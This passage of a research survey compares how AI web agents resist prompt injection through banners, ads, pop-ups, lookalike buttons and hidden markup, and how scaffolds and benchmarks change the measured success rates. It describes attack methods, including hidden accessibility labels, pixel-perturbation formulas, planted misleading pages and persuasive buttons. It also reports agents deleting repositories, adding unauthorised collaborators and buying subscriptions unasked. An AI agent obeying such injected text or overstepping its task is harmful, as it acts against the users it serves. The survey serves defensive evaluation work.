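Operator used the "Subscribe" link in every run with the first two versions, and the hidden-text experiments did not include Operator. The other three models ignored the banner at first but nearly always clicked it after a change that people couldn't see. With the accessibility label, Gemini clicked every time and Claude never did. Claude had clicked in nine runs when the description was ordinary text, so its result with the label reflects how it treats labels more than any caution about ads.

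An attacker can use the same markup, as Boisvert and colleagues did in their banner tests. On the Reddit copy, the ASR over tasks was 80.7% for GPT-4o, 60.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 48.2% for GPT-4o mini. On shopping tasks it ranged from 25.0% to 40.6%, the highest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The banners did less damage than pop-ups. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each completed 11.4% of the Reddit tasks with a banner present, but none with a pop-up.

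A banner attack also works only if the agent sees the banner. In the newspaper study, agents tended to stop at the first adequate offer. When the user asked for discount codes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a banner one screen further down in eight of ten runs, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. An attack in that position would have reached Claude far more often, so a model that searches thoroughly could have a higher attack success rate than one that stops early.

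### Honest advertising, distraction and attack

An advertisement becomes an attack when its author uses deception or hidden instructions to make the agent act against the user's wishes. The clicks on the newspaper's banners were not security failures, because the user wanted a subscription and the banner led to one. If the agent had abandoned the task for an honest but irrelevant offer, it would have been distracted, which is a fault in the agent but needs no attacker. A test can distinguish attacks from distractions by including an honest ad as a control, as Wang and colleagues did with the coffee ad.

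Some cases are harder to classify. The newspaper's site offered a prize draw that required a paid subscription. When the user asked to enter any available prize draws, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription in all ten runs, and Gemini did so in seven. Nitu and colleagues think the models failed to weigh costs against benefits. There was no attacker, although the user may well not have wanted to pay. The researchers had also supplied fictitious card details for tasks that might need them, and an agent could reasonably take these as permission to spend.

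An advertiser can manipulate an agent without breaking a platform's rules. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) truthfully stated in a product listing that the product did not contain a certain substance, which was fictitious. An agent that looked up the substance would find planted web pages linking it to serious harm, and might then rank the product above rivals that lacked the statement.

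In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the search result. It raised the product's ranking by the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro in most product categories, but had little or no effect on GPT-5.4 and the Grok models. The Claude models also readily searched for unknown substances. The attack exploits their caution about harm, so a model that looks careful in other tests may be more vulnerable to this attack. An ASR based on clicks would not count it, because the agent clicks nothing it shouldn't.

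### Decoys that resemble the right button

A banner can also mislead an agent about where to click. Many agents that use screenshots first choose a step, such as opening a deal, and then find the matching button in the image. In *Magnetic Ads*, a student project at the University of Washington, Navot attacked the second stage in two ways.

The simpler attack puts a lookalike button in the ad. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and only has to send it a few queries. Navot needed fewer than five queries per model to make ads that fooled GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Molmo in all three trials of each. Because each model had its own ad and only three trials, we can't use the results to rank the models. They do show that a model may need to perceive pages accurately as well as resist malicious instructions.

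The other attack starts with an ordinary ad and changes its pixels so slightly that people don't notice. The attacker falsely labels the ad as containing the wanted button, then computes a loss L, which measures how far the model's answer is from that label. The attacker adjusts each pixel value p to reduce the loss:

p ← clip(p − ε · sign(∂L/∂p), p₀ − δ, p₀ + δ)

Here ε is the size of each step, p₀ is the pixel's original value and δ is the largest permitted change. The clip function keeps the pixel within δ of p₀, and the attacker repeats the step many times. Calculating ∂L/∂p requires access to the model's internals, which is realistic for open models but not for closed ones.

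Navot demonstrated this version only on YOLOv8 Nano, a small object detector retrained on about 60 screenshots from three shopping sites. After 150 rounds, with changes limited to 5% of a pixel's range, the detector placed the wanted buttons inside the ad with over 60% confidence. A different screen resolution could make the attack fail. Because the detector is not a language model, the experiment provides no evidence of how easily invisible changes would fool the agents in other banner tests.

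### A false warning on a real page

In *ClawTrap*, Zhao and Cui (2026) asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to visit the real Google homepage and describe what was there. Their software intercepted the web traffic and inserted a false security warning into the page. This attack requires control of the connection between the agent and the site, which an advertiser doesn't have. Zhao and Cui classify the warning as a pop-up, but ClawTrap's demonstration page, *Iframe Injection*, describes it as a banner.

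The agent identified the warning as suspicious or injected when it ran on GPT-5.4, GLM-5 or Qwen3.5-397B. With GPT-5-nano, it mostly listed technical details, such as the page's title and scripts, and did not flag the warning as a security problem. Zhao and Cui consider that response riskier, although the agent did not obey the warning. They report individual examples but no ASR. GPT-5-nano is smaller and older than GPT-5.4, so comparing them can't separate the effects of size and age.

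### Wider gaps, and much newer models

Models have differed more in how well they resist advertisements than in how well they resist pop-ups. Ying and colleagues tested nine models against both pop-ups and AdInject-style ads, with 30 tasks per model for each attack. The ads achieved the attacker's goal in 28 tasks with Seed-1.5-VL, 26 with GPT-4o, 20 each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 with Claude Sonnet 4, 13 with GLM-4.5V, 12 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, and only one each with UI-TARS-1.5 and Aguvis. Pop-ups succeeded in at least 23 tasks with every model and in all 30 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, so resistance to one kind of attack is a poor guide to resistance to the other.

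All those models, and the ones in the AdInject and newspaper tests, date from 2025 or earlier. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide much newer evidence in *ANGLER*. They ran eight models in the same scaffold on nine imitation websites, giving each model an accessibility tree and a screenshot. Their banners claimed that the page was out of date or needed attention, and their ads promised help with the task. Clicking on either led to a second page that tried to complete the attack. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker's change to the site was still in place at the end of the run.

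| Model | Banners: clicked | Banners: ASR over runs | Ads: clicked | Ads: ASR over runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.3% | 39.3% | 56.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 24.5% | 58.0% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 59.9% | 37.4% | 55.9% | 38.1% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 49.5% | 7.4% | 54.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 42.6% | 13.2% | 34.8% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 40.1% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.5% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
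| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost never clicked on banners or ads, and neither kind of attack succeeded against them. Even the weakest of the eight models completed 41.2% of tasks on clean pages, so incompetence can't explain this resistance. The attacks also adapted to each model, so the newer models weren't just recognising a familiar ad. However, an attacker's instruction succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol in 32.5% of runs when it was part of the user's own request.

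Among the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked ads about as often as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded less than a third as often. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may abandon the malicious path after the first click. AdInject's measure stops at that click, so it would not have shown the difference in success rates.

A recent release date is no guarantee of resistance. GLM-5V-Turbo came out in 2026, and ads succeeded against it more often than against GPT-4o.

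## How the scaffold changes a model's apparent robustness

Huang and colleagues ran all eight models in one scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain the gaps they measured between models. Most published rates come from different scaffolds, which can change the results substantially. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Browser Use and in Anthropic's own computer-use scaffold. Pop-ups on an imitation Amazon page achieved the attacker's goal in 100% of test cases in Browser Use and 31.7% in Anthropic's scaffold. On an imitation Messenger page, where the attack came as a chat message, the rates were 16.7% in Browser Use and 46.2% in Anthropic's scaffold. These differences don't measure the scaffold alone, because each scaffold had its own test cases and Anthropic's could also open files and run commands. Still, a reader who saw only one of these four figures could easily misjudge the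 model.

### Eight parts that can move the ASR

*Harness Matters* (2026), a comparison of web-agent scaffolds, classifies them by four choices. The user's request can go to the model unchanged, or another model can rewrite it first. The model can receive the page as text alone or with images. One planner can run the whole task, or several can share it. Either fixed rules or a model can turn the chosen action into a click. The table divides the scaffold into more parts and lists ways each part can change the ASR while the model stays the same.

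| Part of the scaffold | How it can raise the ASR | How it can lower the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Page view | Removes signs that a text is hidden or comes from a stranger | Leaves the attack out, or is too long for the model |
| Truncation | Keeps the attack and cuts the content around it | Cuts the attack |
| System prompt | Tells the agent to finish the task whatever happens | Warns against instructions in web pages |
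| Placement of the user's goal | States the goal once, far from the latest page | Repeats the goal beside each page |
| Action format | Makes the attacker's button easy to hit, for example by number | Requires exact coordinates, which a weak model misses |
| Memory | Carries the attacker's instruction into later steps | Keeps the original plan in view |
| Step limit | Gives the agent time to reach the attack and carry it out | Ends the run first |
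| Confirmation prompts | Let an attack through if the user approves everything | Let the user stop a harmful action |

Page view and action format often jointly affect how robust an agent appears. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) describes a harmless privacy notice that popped up over a flight-booking form. An agent using screenshots recognised the notice but kept clicking the wrong coordinates until it ran out of steps. An agent using an accessibility tree tried to use the form behind the notice, the mistake that Vardanyan warned of. If the notice had been an attack, both agents might have avoided the attacker's button because of these errors rather than good judgement.

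Changing how an agent sees the page doesn't always change the result. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an accessibility tree, with and without a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 with both, a difference that chance could easily explain. But the agent completed only about one task in ten on pages without attacks, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

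Many scaffolds have to trim long pages. *FocusAgent* lists a smaller surface for prompt injections among the benefits of trimming. When trimming lowers the ASR by removing attacks, the user is safer, but the lower ASR doesn't show how the model would have responded to those attacks.

Warnings in the system prompt have unpredictable effects. In *VPI-Bench*, the same warning lowered the ASR for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) tests agents that use imitation websites and a desktop computer together. On 50 high-risk tasks, a warning still left the ASR near 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's Operator. In the AdInject tests, a warning worked much better beside the user's request than in the system prompt.

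Memory and step limits matter because an attack can appear early or late in a run. *VPI-Bench* compared early and late attacks in emails and chat messages, and found Claude 3.5 Sonnet more vulnerable to late ones and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more vulnerable to early ones. A test that puts every attack on the first page would favour Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A short step limit can make slow agents look more robust, because they may run out of steps before they reach the attack or finish what the attacker wants. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tests attack timing and step limits separately. In one experiment it moves the injection to a later step in the same 20 scenarios, and in another it changes the limit on turns.

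Operator asks the user before critical actions and runs a separate check for injections. In *RedTeamCUA*, 30.9% of attacks succeeded in at least one of three runs when the testers approved every request. The figure fell to 7.6% when they counted an attack as stopped if it triggered the injection check or a request for permission during the attacker's task. This lower figure applies only if the user refuses every such request. Most of the drop probably came from the injection check, which stopped 30 attacks in a follow-up with 50 tasks, while requests for permission stopped three.

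### Injections found on real websites

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied the page view in a much larger experiment, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases for phrases typical of prompt injections. After checking the matches, they had 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends with a page. Some injections promoted a job candidate or a product, and others told AI crawlers to stay away or tried to make them produce nonsense, so not all were attacks on users.

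The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different injection. Every model received every page in four forms, which made 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page.

| Page view | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
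| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot, a structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues attribute the errors to the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. HTML and raw responses are much longer than the other two forms, and some pages exceeded the limit. A model that fails this way cannot follow the injection, so the run counts as a failed attack even though the model did not resist the injection. A model with a small context window can therefore look robust because the page doesn't fit.

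Page length explains only part of the gap between the page views. Excluding the runs that ended in errors raises the rate to about 1.4% for HTML and about 0.3% for raw responses, both still far below the rate for plain text. This correction is rough, because the longest pages may differ from the others in more than length.

Khodayari and colleagues offer another explanation. HTML shows when a sentence is inside a comment or hidden by a style, and a snapshot shows which parts of the page are visible. Plain text lacks these signs, so a hidden instruction looks like an ordinary sentence. But an injection in a server header reaches the model only in the raw response, so the four forms don't always contain the same attack. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) avoids this problem by making its page views from the same HTML and checking that the injection appears in each one.

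Models with up to 8 billion parameters followed the injection in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for medium-sized models, 1.2% for large ones and 0.6% for the two closed models, whose sizes are not public. On plain text, the rate was 8.0% for the small models and 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups, so a scaffold that strips pages to text exposes small models most. The closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and the small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

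These low rates are weak evidence of how often a pop-up would work, because the injections were mostly crude, fixed texts and the models only had to write a summary. Khodayari and colleagues warn that agents with different tasks, different tools and longer runs could be more or less vulnerable.

### From a chatbot to an agent, part by part

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the rest of the scaffold in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* They tested harmful requests from the user, such as a request to write a phishing email, rather than attacks placed on a web page. The model was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the scaffold was OpenHands, an open-source platform. They made ten requests three times each, first to the model alone and then with parts of the scaffold added.

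| What GPT-4o ran in | Refused at once | Never refused |
|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 100% | 0% |
| User's goal added to the system prompt | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Actions also generated one step at a time | 73.3% | 26.7% |
| History of actions and pages also added, giving the full agent | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The paper's main comparison uses the last column, which shows 46.6% for the agent and 0% for the model alone. The agent carried out the harmful request in 33.3% of runs.

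Chiang and colleagues identify the three additions in the table as factors. They suggest that safety training rarely covers user requests placed in the system prompt, that a model working step by step can miss the overall purpose, and that a long history makes harmful requests harder to detect. The factors interact, since adding a list of possible actions had no effect until the goal was also in the system prompt. OpenHands also has a model rephrase the user's request, and removing that step raised the refusal rate by 13.3 points.

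With 30 runs per version, the first increase was only two runs, and the second and third were six runs each. The total rise from 0 to 14 runs is convincing, but how much each factor contributed is uncertain. The websites also mattered. On real sites instead of imitations, the agent refused at once in only 10% of runs, but it completed the harmful task in 3.3%, probably because real pages are harder to use.

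These results don't transfer directly to pop-ups and banners. A model should refuse a harmful request from its user, but when it encounters a pop-up it should keep following the user and ignore the page. Putting the user's goal in the system prompt could therefore make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests and less likely to obey pop-ups, though Chiang and colleagues did not test this.

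### One model, several scaffolds

*MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues, provides a test with real page attacks. Its software first watches the agent do its normal task and ranks the parts of the page that the agent reads. It puts a placeholder in the most promising spot, rewrites the malicious instruction until the model's next step departs from the task, and then runs the whole attack. The software tries new wording if the agent ignored the instruction, or another spot if the instruction never reached the model, for example because the scaffold had cut it off.

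The researchers ran GPT-4o in Browser Use and in Agent-E, where it had to manage issues on a code-hosting site. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which the agent took up the attacker's goal and the number in which it completed that goal.

| Attacker's goal | Browser Use, taken up | Browser Use, completed | Agent-E, taken up | Agent-E, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the repository | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
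| Add an unauthorised collaborator | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Send repository activity to the attacker | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Browser Use adopted the attacker's goal slightly more often than Agent-E (11 of 15 runs against 9), but Agent-E completed it more often (7 runs against 3). Syros and colleagues attribute the difference in completion to how Agent-E divides its work. A planner writes the plan, and a separate executor operates the browser and reports only whether each step succeeded. If an attack takes over the executor, the planner can't see what is happening or intervene. In Browser Use, one model both plans and clicks, and it sometimes noticed the problem and returned to the user's task. The explanation is plausible, but 15 runs per scaffold is a small sample, and the software adapted its attacks to each agent.

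*LoginTrap* also kept GPT-4o fixed and compared Browser Use, LiteWebAgent and Skyvern. Its attack, a false demand to log in, worked in all three scaffolds, but the agents varied a good deal in how reliably they completed the whole sequence. Browser Use, for example, could click in response to the false demand very quickly but had fewer ways to keep track of the form after the page changed. A test that counts first clicks could therefore rank these scaffolds differently from one that counts submitted passwords.

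In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three scaffolds for personal assistants. They placed the attack in a web page, an email or a file of working instructions, and counted it as successful if the agent fully completed the harmful action in at least two of three runs.

| Scaffold | Web pages | Emails | Instruction files | Overall ASR over cases |
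|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| NemoClaw | 20.8% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 45.8% |
| Nanobot | 33.3% | 62.5% | 50.0% | 48.6% |

NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with limits on network and file access, had almost the same attack success rate (ASR) for web pages as OpenClaw. Nanobot's was 13 points higher than OpenClaw's. But the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw can't come from the benchmark's full set of 40 web cases, although they would fit 24. If 24 cases were used, Nanobot and NemoClaw differed by three. The choice of model had a larger effect in this study, with the ASR for web pages ranging from 20% to 60% across five models in OpenClaw.

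A scaffold would do little harm to a ranking if it raised or lowered every model's ASR by the same amount. In symbols, the ASR of model m in scaffold s is

ASR(m, s) = a + bₘ + cₛ + dₘₛ

where a is the overall average, bₘ is the model's contribution, cₛ is the scaffold's, and dₘₛ is an effect specific to that pair. If dₘₛ is always zero, every scaffold ranks the models in the same order. If it isn't, the order can depend on the scaffold.

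Some evidence suggests that dₘₛ is often not zero. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested two models with each of two scaffolds and found ASRs between 41.7% and 68.6%. On a separate measure of irregular behaviour under attack, the scaffolds differed by one point with GPT-5 and by 19 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A much larger study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), points to the same conclusion, though it tested general safety questions rather than page attacks. It scored 60,112 answers from six models, with and without scaffolds. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation overall. But on questions that test whether a model flatters its user, a scaffold that splits each question between several calls lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, changes that an average across models would have hidden.

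### Freezing one moment of a run

Testers can remove most of the scaffold's influence by testing a single call to the model. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) does this in a benchmark called b3. A model has no memory of its own between calls, so everything that affects its next output must be in the input. A tester can therefore save that input at a chosen moment, insert an attack and score the output. The researchers call such a saved moment a threat snapshot.

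The benchmark has ten applications, each in three versions. The first has a simple system prompt, the second has a stronger prompt and often more harmless text, and the third adds a check in which the same model judges the output. To collect attacks, the researchers set up a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and the researchers kept the 210 that worked best on average across seven models. Each of 34 models then faced 21 attacks in each of the 30 snapshots, five times over. Every output receives a score s between 0 and 1 for how well it serves the attacker, and the model's vulnerability is the average:

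V(m) = (1/30) Σ [ (1/21) Σ [ (1/5) Σ s ] ]

The sums run over snapshots, attacks and repetitions, from left to right. Because s can take values between 0 and 1, V is an average degree of success and not quite an ASR.

The method gives every model the same input, so a model can't score well by getting lost before it reaches the attack. Testing 34 models is practical because the method doesn't require running a complete agent. The result was also stable across the three versions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least vulnerable model in each.

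The b3 benchmark tests a model at a single frozen moment. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure how well a model does its normal work or how likely an agent is to meet the attack, and that it doesn't follow an attack through later steps. It would therefore miss the recoveries that Syros and colleagues saw in Browser Use. Closed models may also include their providers' filters, which the open models lack. The benchmark covers text attacks on many kinds of application, so its scores aren't success rates for pop-ups or banners.

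*RedTeamCUA* starts the agent on the page with the attack and then lets the run continue. On 50 tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Anthropic's computer-use tools was 100% with this method and 50% when the agent started from the beginning. For Operator with every request approved, the figures were 94% and 42%. In the 50 full runs, Claude failed to reach the attack 15 times and Operator 11 times. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers had picked these tasks for their high ASR when agents started at the attack.

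Evaluators can also record a complete run and replay it up to the attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan that uses 85 such recordings from coding and personal assistants. The report warns that replaying a run on a different model can cause unexpected behaviour. The model under test receives a history of decisions it might never have made, so the model that produced the recording may have an advantage.

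### A common scaffold or each developer's own

A comparison can put every model in one common scaffold, or test each model in the scaffold its developer tuned for it. In the formula above, a common scaffold makes cₛ the same for every model, so it drops out of the comparison. But dₘₛ remains, because no scaffold suits all models equally well. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found that more capable models made better use of the extra information that HTML contains and an accessibility tree lacks. Choosing one page view for all models therefore affects which of them can work at their best.

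The developer's own scaffold avoids this handicap and is closer to what customers use. For this reason, *Who Pays the Price?* argues that testers must measure the risk on complete deployed systems. But prompts, tools and safeguards then differ along with the model, so any of these might explain a low attack success rate.

*RedTeamCUA* tested two Claude models with two scaffolds, the common one from the OSWorld benchmark and one that used Anthropic's own computer-use tools. The ASR counts attacks that succeeded in at least one of three runs. The other columns show how often the agent tried to do what the attacker wanted, whether or not it succeeded.

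| Model | Common scaffold, ASR | Common scaffold, attempted | Anthropic's tools, ASR | Anthropic's tools, attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% | 64.3% | 31.2% | 74.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% | 59.0% | 42.9% | 64.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly lower ASR than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the common scaffold and a clearly higher one with Anthropic's tools, but it attempted the attacker's task less often in both. Anthropic's tools made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more likely to attempt the task but less able to complete it, so its lower ASR with those tools doesn't show better judgement. The test setup may have caused some of these failures, because OSWorld can't execute the action format Anthropic's tools use and GPT-4o had to translate each action into mouse and keyboard commands. A test in the developer's own scaffold can therefore include components the developer didn't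 choose.

Comparing models in the same scaffold is a better starting point for finding out how much of an ASR is due to the model, and using several scaffolds is better still. *Harness Matters* runs six scaffold configurations with different models, which can reveal a model that does well in only one of them. It also includes two commercial agents with their default models, Gemini Computer Use with Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Computer Use with Claude Haiku 4.5, but those two can be compared only as complete products.

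## Differences between model families

In tests that use the same attacks on models from several companies, Claude models have often had the lowest attack success rates. The ranking of the other models varies between tests, and the newest releases may have changed which models do best. The largest of these tests was a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

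### A competition with 13 models

Each scenario began partway through an agent's work. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. They wrote text for one marked place in the data the agent would read next, such as an email, a code comment or a web page. The agent then had one turn, in which it could use its tools several times. Real attackers know much less than the participants did, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

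Most scenarios used two judges to check that an attack both did harm and hid it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the attack failed unless every score exceeded 7. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of all attempts that passed, including attempts that participants tried out but never submitted for judging.

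Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as email or shopping functions, 15 involved coding, and only eight involved using a screen. In those eight, which are the closest to pop-up and banner attacks, the agent worked from screenshots of small web interfaces, such as a booking system, and the attack text appeared in sidebars, ads and other places that an outsider might control. Three of the 13 models can't process images, so they were not tested on these scenarios.

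Across all scored scenarios, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The GPT-5 models also had much lower rates than most of the others. At least one attack worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

On screens, attacks succeeded in 16.2% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% against Opus 4.5. The relative gap was similar in the tool scenarios, but both rates were lower, at 8.9% and 0.6%. A company that judged Gemini 2.5 Pro by its results with tools would therefore have underestimated the risk of letting it browse. Across all models together, however, attacks succeeded less often on screens (3.13%) than with tools (4.82%).

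Part of the gap between these two models comes from the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases. For Opus 4.5, the figures were roughly 2% and 23.7%. If harmful actions alone had counted, Gemini's rate would have been about eight times Opus's instead of 17 times.

Participants could choose which model to attack, which might have distorted the comparison, but the platform hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person. Most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between that number and the attack success rate. They also asked providers to switch off their filters. Thinking mode could still have affected the comparison, since it was off for most models but on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Haiku 4.5. So could the few skilled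 participants who produced a large share of the successes. Anthropic, whose models performed best, had proposed the competition and advised on its design.

### The later benchmark in Anthropic's system card

Gray Swan and its partners then built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, with 28 new scenarios in coding, tool use and screen use. Participants again supplied the attacks, and the benchmark keeps 1,130 that worked well across models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, with all models running in thinking mode.

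| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The weakest Claude model in the table had about a third the attack success rate of the best model from another company. Anthropic also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that the model's result isn't comparable, because participants had used it to develop the attacks. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on this benchmark.

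The size of the lead depends on the number of attempts. With one attempt, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 3.1%, roughly a fifteenfold gap. Within 15 attempts the gap was tenfold. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Sol, with p = 0.031 and k = 15, this gives about 38%, almost twice the measured 20.0%. The successful attacks on Sol must therefore be concentrated in certain scenarios where many attacks work, while almost none do in the others. A different choice of scenarios could change Sol's rate substantially.

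These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the best-performing model, although outsiders wrote the attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI tested its three GPT-5.6 models against indirect injections and measured average ASRs of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The order is reversed in Anthropic's table, and the gaps there are far larger. Both sets of results may be correct, because the attacks and scenarios differ.

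### Buttons and links on copied websites

Neither of Gray Swan's tests is mainly about web pages. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* focuses on them more and uses copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The attacker could change only text that the site's users can edit, such as the location of a calendar event, and add a button or link there with persuasive wording. The agent received each page as an accessibility tree. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the button or link and landed on the attacker's site.

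The researchers wrote 35 texts by combining seven principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with five known ways of manipulating language models. They paired each text with 18 ordinary tasks, for 630 runs per model.

| Model | Clean success rate | Successful attacks, of 630 runs | ASR over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80 | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 104 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 128 | 20% |
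| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 171 | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 192 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 273 | 43% |

GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and also completed the most tasks, so its result is convincing. Llama's second-lowest ASR is not convincing, because the model completed only 22% of clean tasks and may have failed to reach or operate the attacker's button. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model also from OpenAI, had twice the ASR of GPT-5, so knowing which company made a model is little help in predicting its ASR. The published error margins are below four points, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because the runs reuse the same 18 tasks.

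Small changes to the page often mattered more than the choice of model. On one email task, the researchers tried all 35 texts with a link and again with a button. With the button, the ASR rose from 6% to 46% for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, and from 9% to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These increases of 40 to 57 points exceed the 30-point gap between the best and worst models in the table. Many sites remove buttons from text that users submit, so the link results may be closer to what a commenter could achieve.

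Changing the wording of an attack could also change how the models ranked. The researchers changed at most a fifth of the attack text so that it mentioned the user's task. On a calendar task, this raised the ASR from 8.6% to 42.9% for DeepSeek-R1 but only from 2.9% to 5.7% for GPT-5. On a food delivery task, the ASR rose from 0% to 31.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell slightly for DeepSeek-R1, from 22.9% to 20.0%. The tailored text thus moved Gemini from tied for most robust to least robust on that task. Each of these rates comes from only 35 runs.

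### Do attacks transfer between models?

TRAP also shows how often an attack that worked on one model worked on another. Each row below gives the share of successful attacks on one model that also succeeded against each of the others.

| Worked on | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 73.8% | 90.0% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 88.8% |
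| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.7% | – | 77.9% | 68.3% | 72.1% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56.2% | 63.3% | – | 69.5% | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% | 41.5% | 52.0% | – | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 59.9% | – | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 29.3% | 39.2% | 47.6% | 53.5% | – |

Attacks that worked on GPT-5 usually worked on the other models too, but most attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 failed against GPT-5. The researchers conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

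The asymmetry itself is less informative than it looks. Every model faced the same 630 combinations of task and text. If n(A) of them succeeded against model A, and n(A, B) succeeded against both A and B, the transfer rate is

T(A→B) = n(A, B) / n(A)

The transfer rate between two models has the same numerator in both directions, so it is always higher for the model with fewer successful attacks, regardless of why fewer succeeded. For example, 72 combinations succeeded against both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is 90.0% of the 80 that succeeded against GPT-5 but only 56.2% of the 128 that succeeded against Claude.

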